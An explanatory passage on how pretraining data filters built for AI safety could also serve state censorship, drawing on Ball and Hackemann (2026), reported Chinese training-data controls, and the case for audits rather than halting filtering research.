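A filter that removes instructions for making a weapon can also remove information about a massacre or an opposition party. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make models safer are also improving censors' tools. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of everyone else.

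Their main example is China, where, according to a 2024 Financial Times report, companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of keywords that violate "core socialist values". The authorities also blocked Hugging Face in 2023, and the Communist Party's official newspaper developed its own corpus of approved text for training models.

Ball and Hackemann rate filtering as the most demanding of the methods they compare, because it requires control of the training pipeline and a lot of computing power. It also changes a model more deeply than the other methods. A user can sometimes persuade a chatbot to answer a question it first refused, but can't get it to recall an event that was never in its training data. A censor could therefore use filtering for the same durability that O'Brien and colleagues wanted when removing information about weapons.

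Missing knowledge is also harder to notice than a refusal. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered medical questions with fluent nonsense, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A model trained on no text about a political event might similarly invent an account of it, and a user unfamiliar with the event would have no sign that anything was missing.

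The risk of censorship is a weaker reason to stop research on filtering. Governments censored the web with lists of keywords and addresses long before LLMs, and those methods already work on training data. Better classifiers would mainly help a censor remove viewpoints that have no fixed vocabulary. Censorship by filtering also has limits, since a reader can put a banned article in the prompt and a programmer can fine-tune an open model on banned books.

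Ball and Hackemann want competition between models, public education and audits of how companies shape their models, but they do not call for an end to the research. An auditor of a pretraining filter would need to see what the company had removed as well as what it had kept. Dodge and colleagues could show whose writing C4's word list had excluded only because they could rebuild the corpus without that list.
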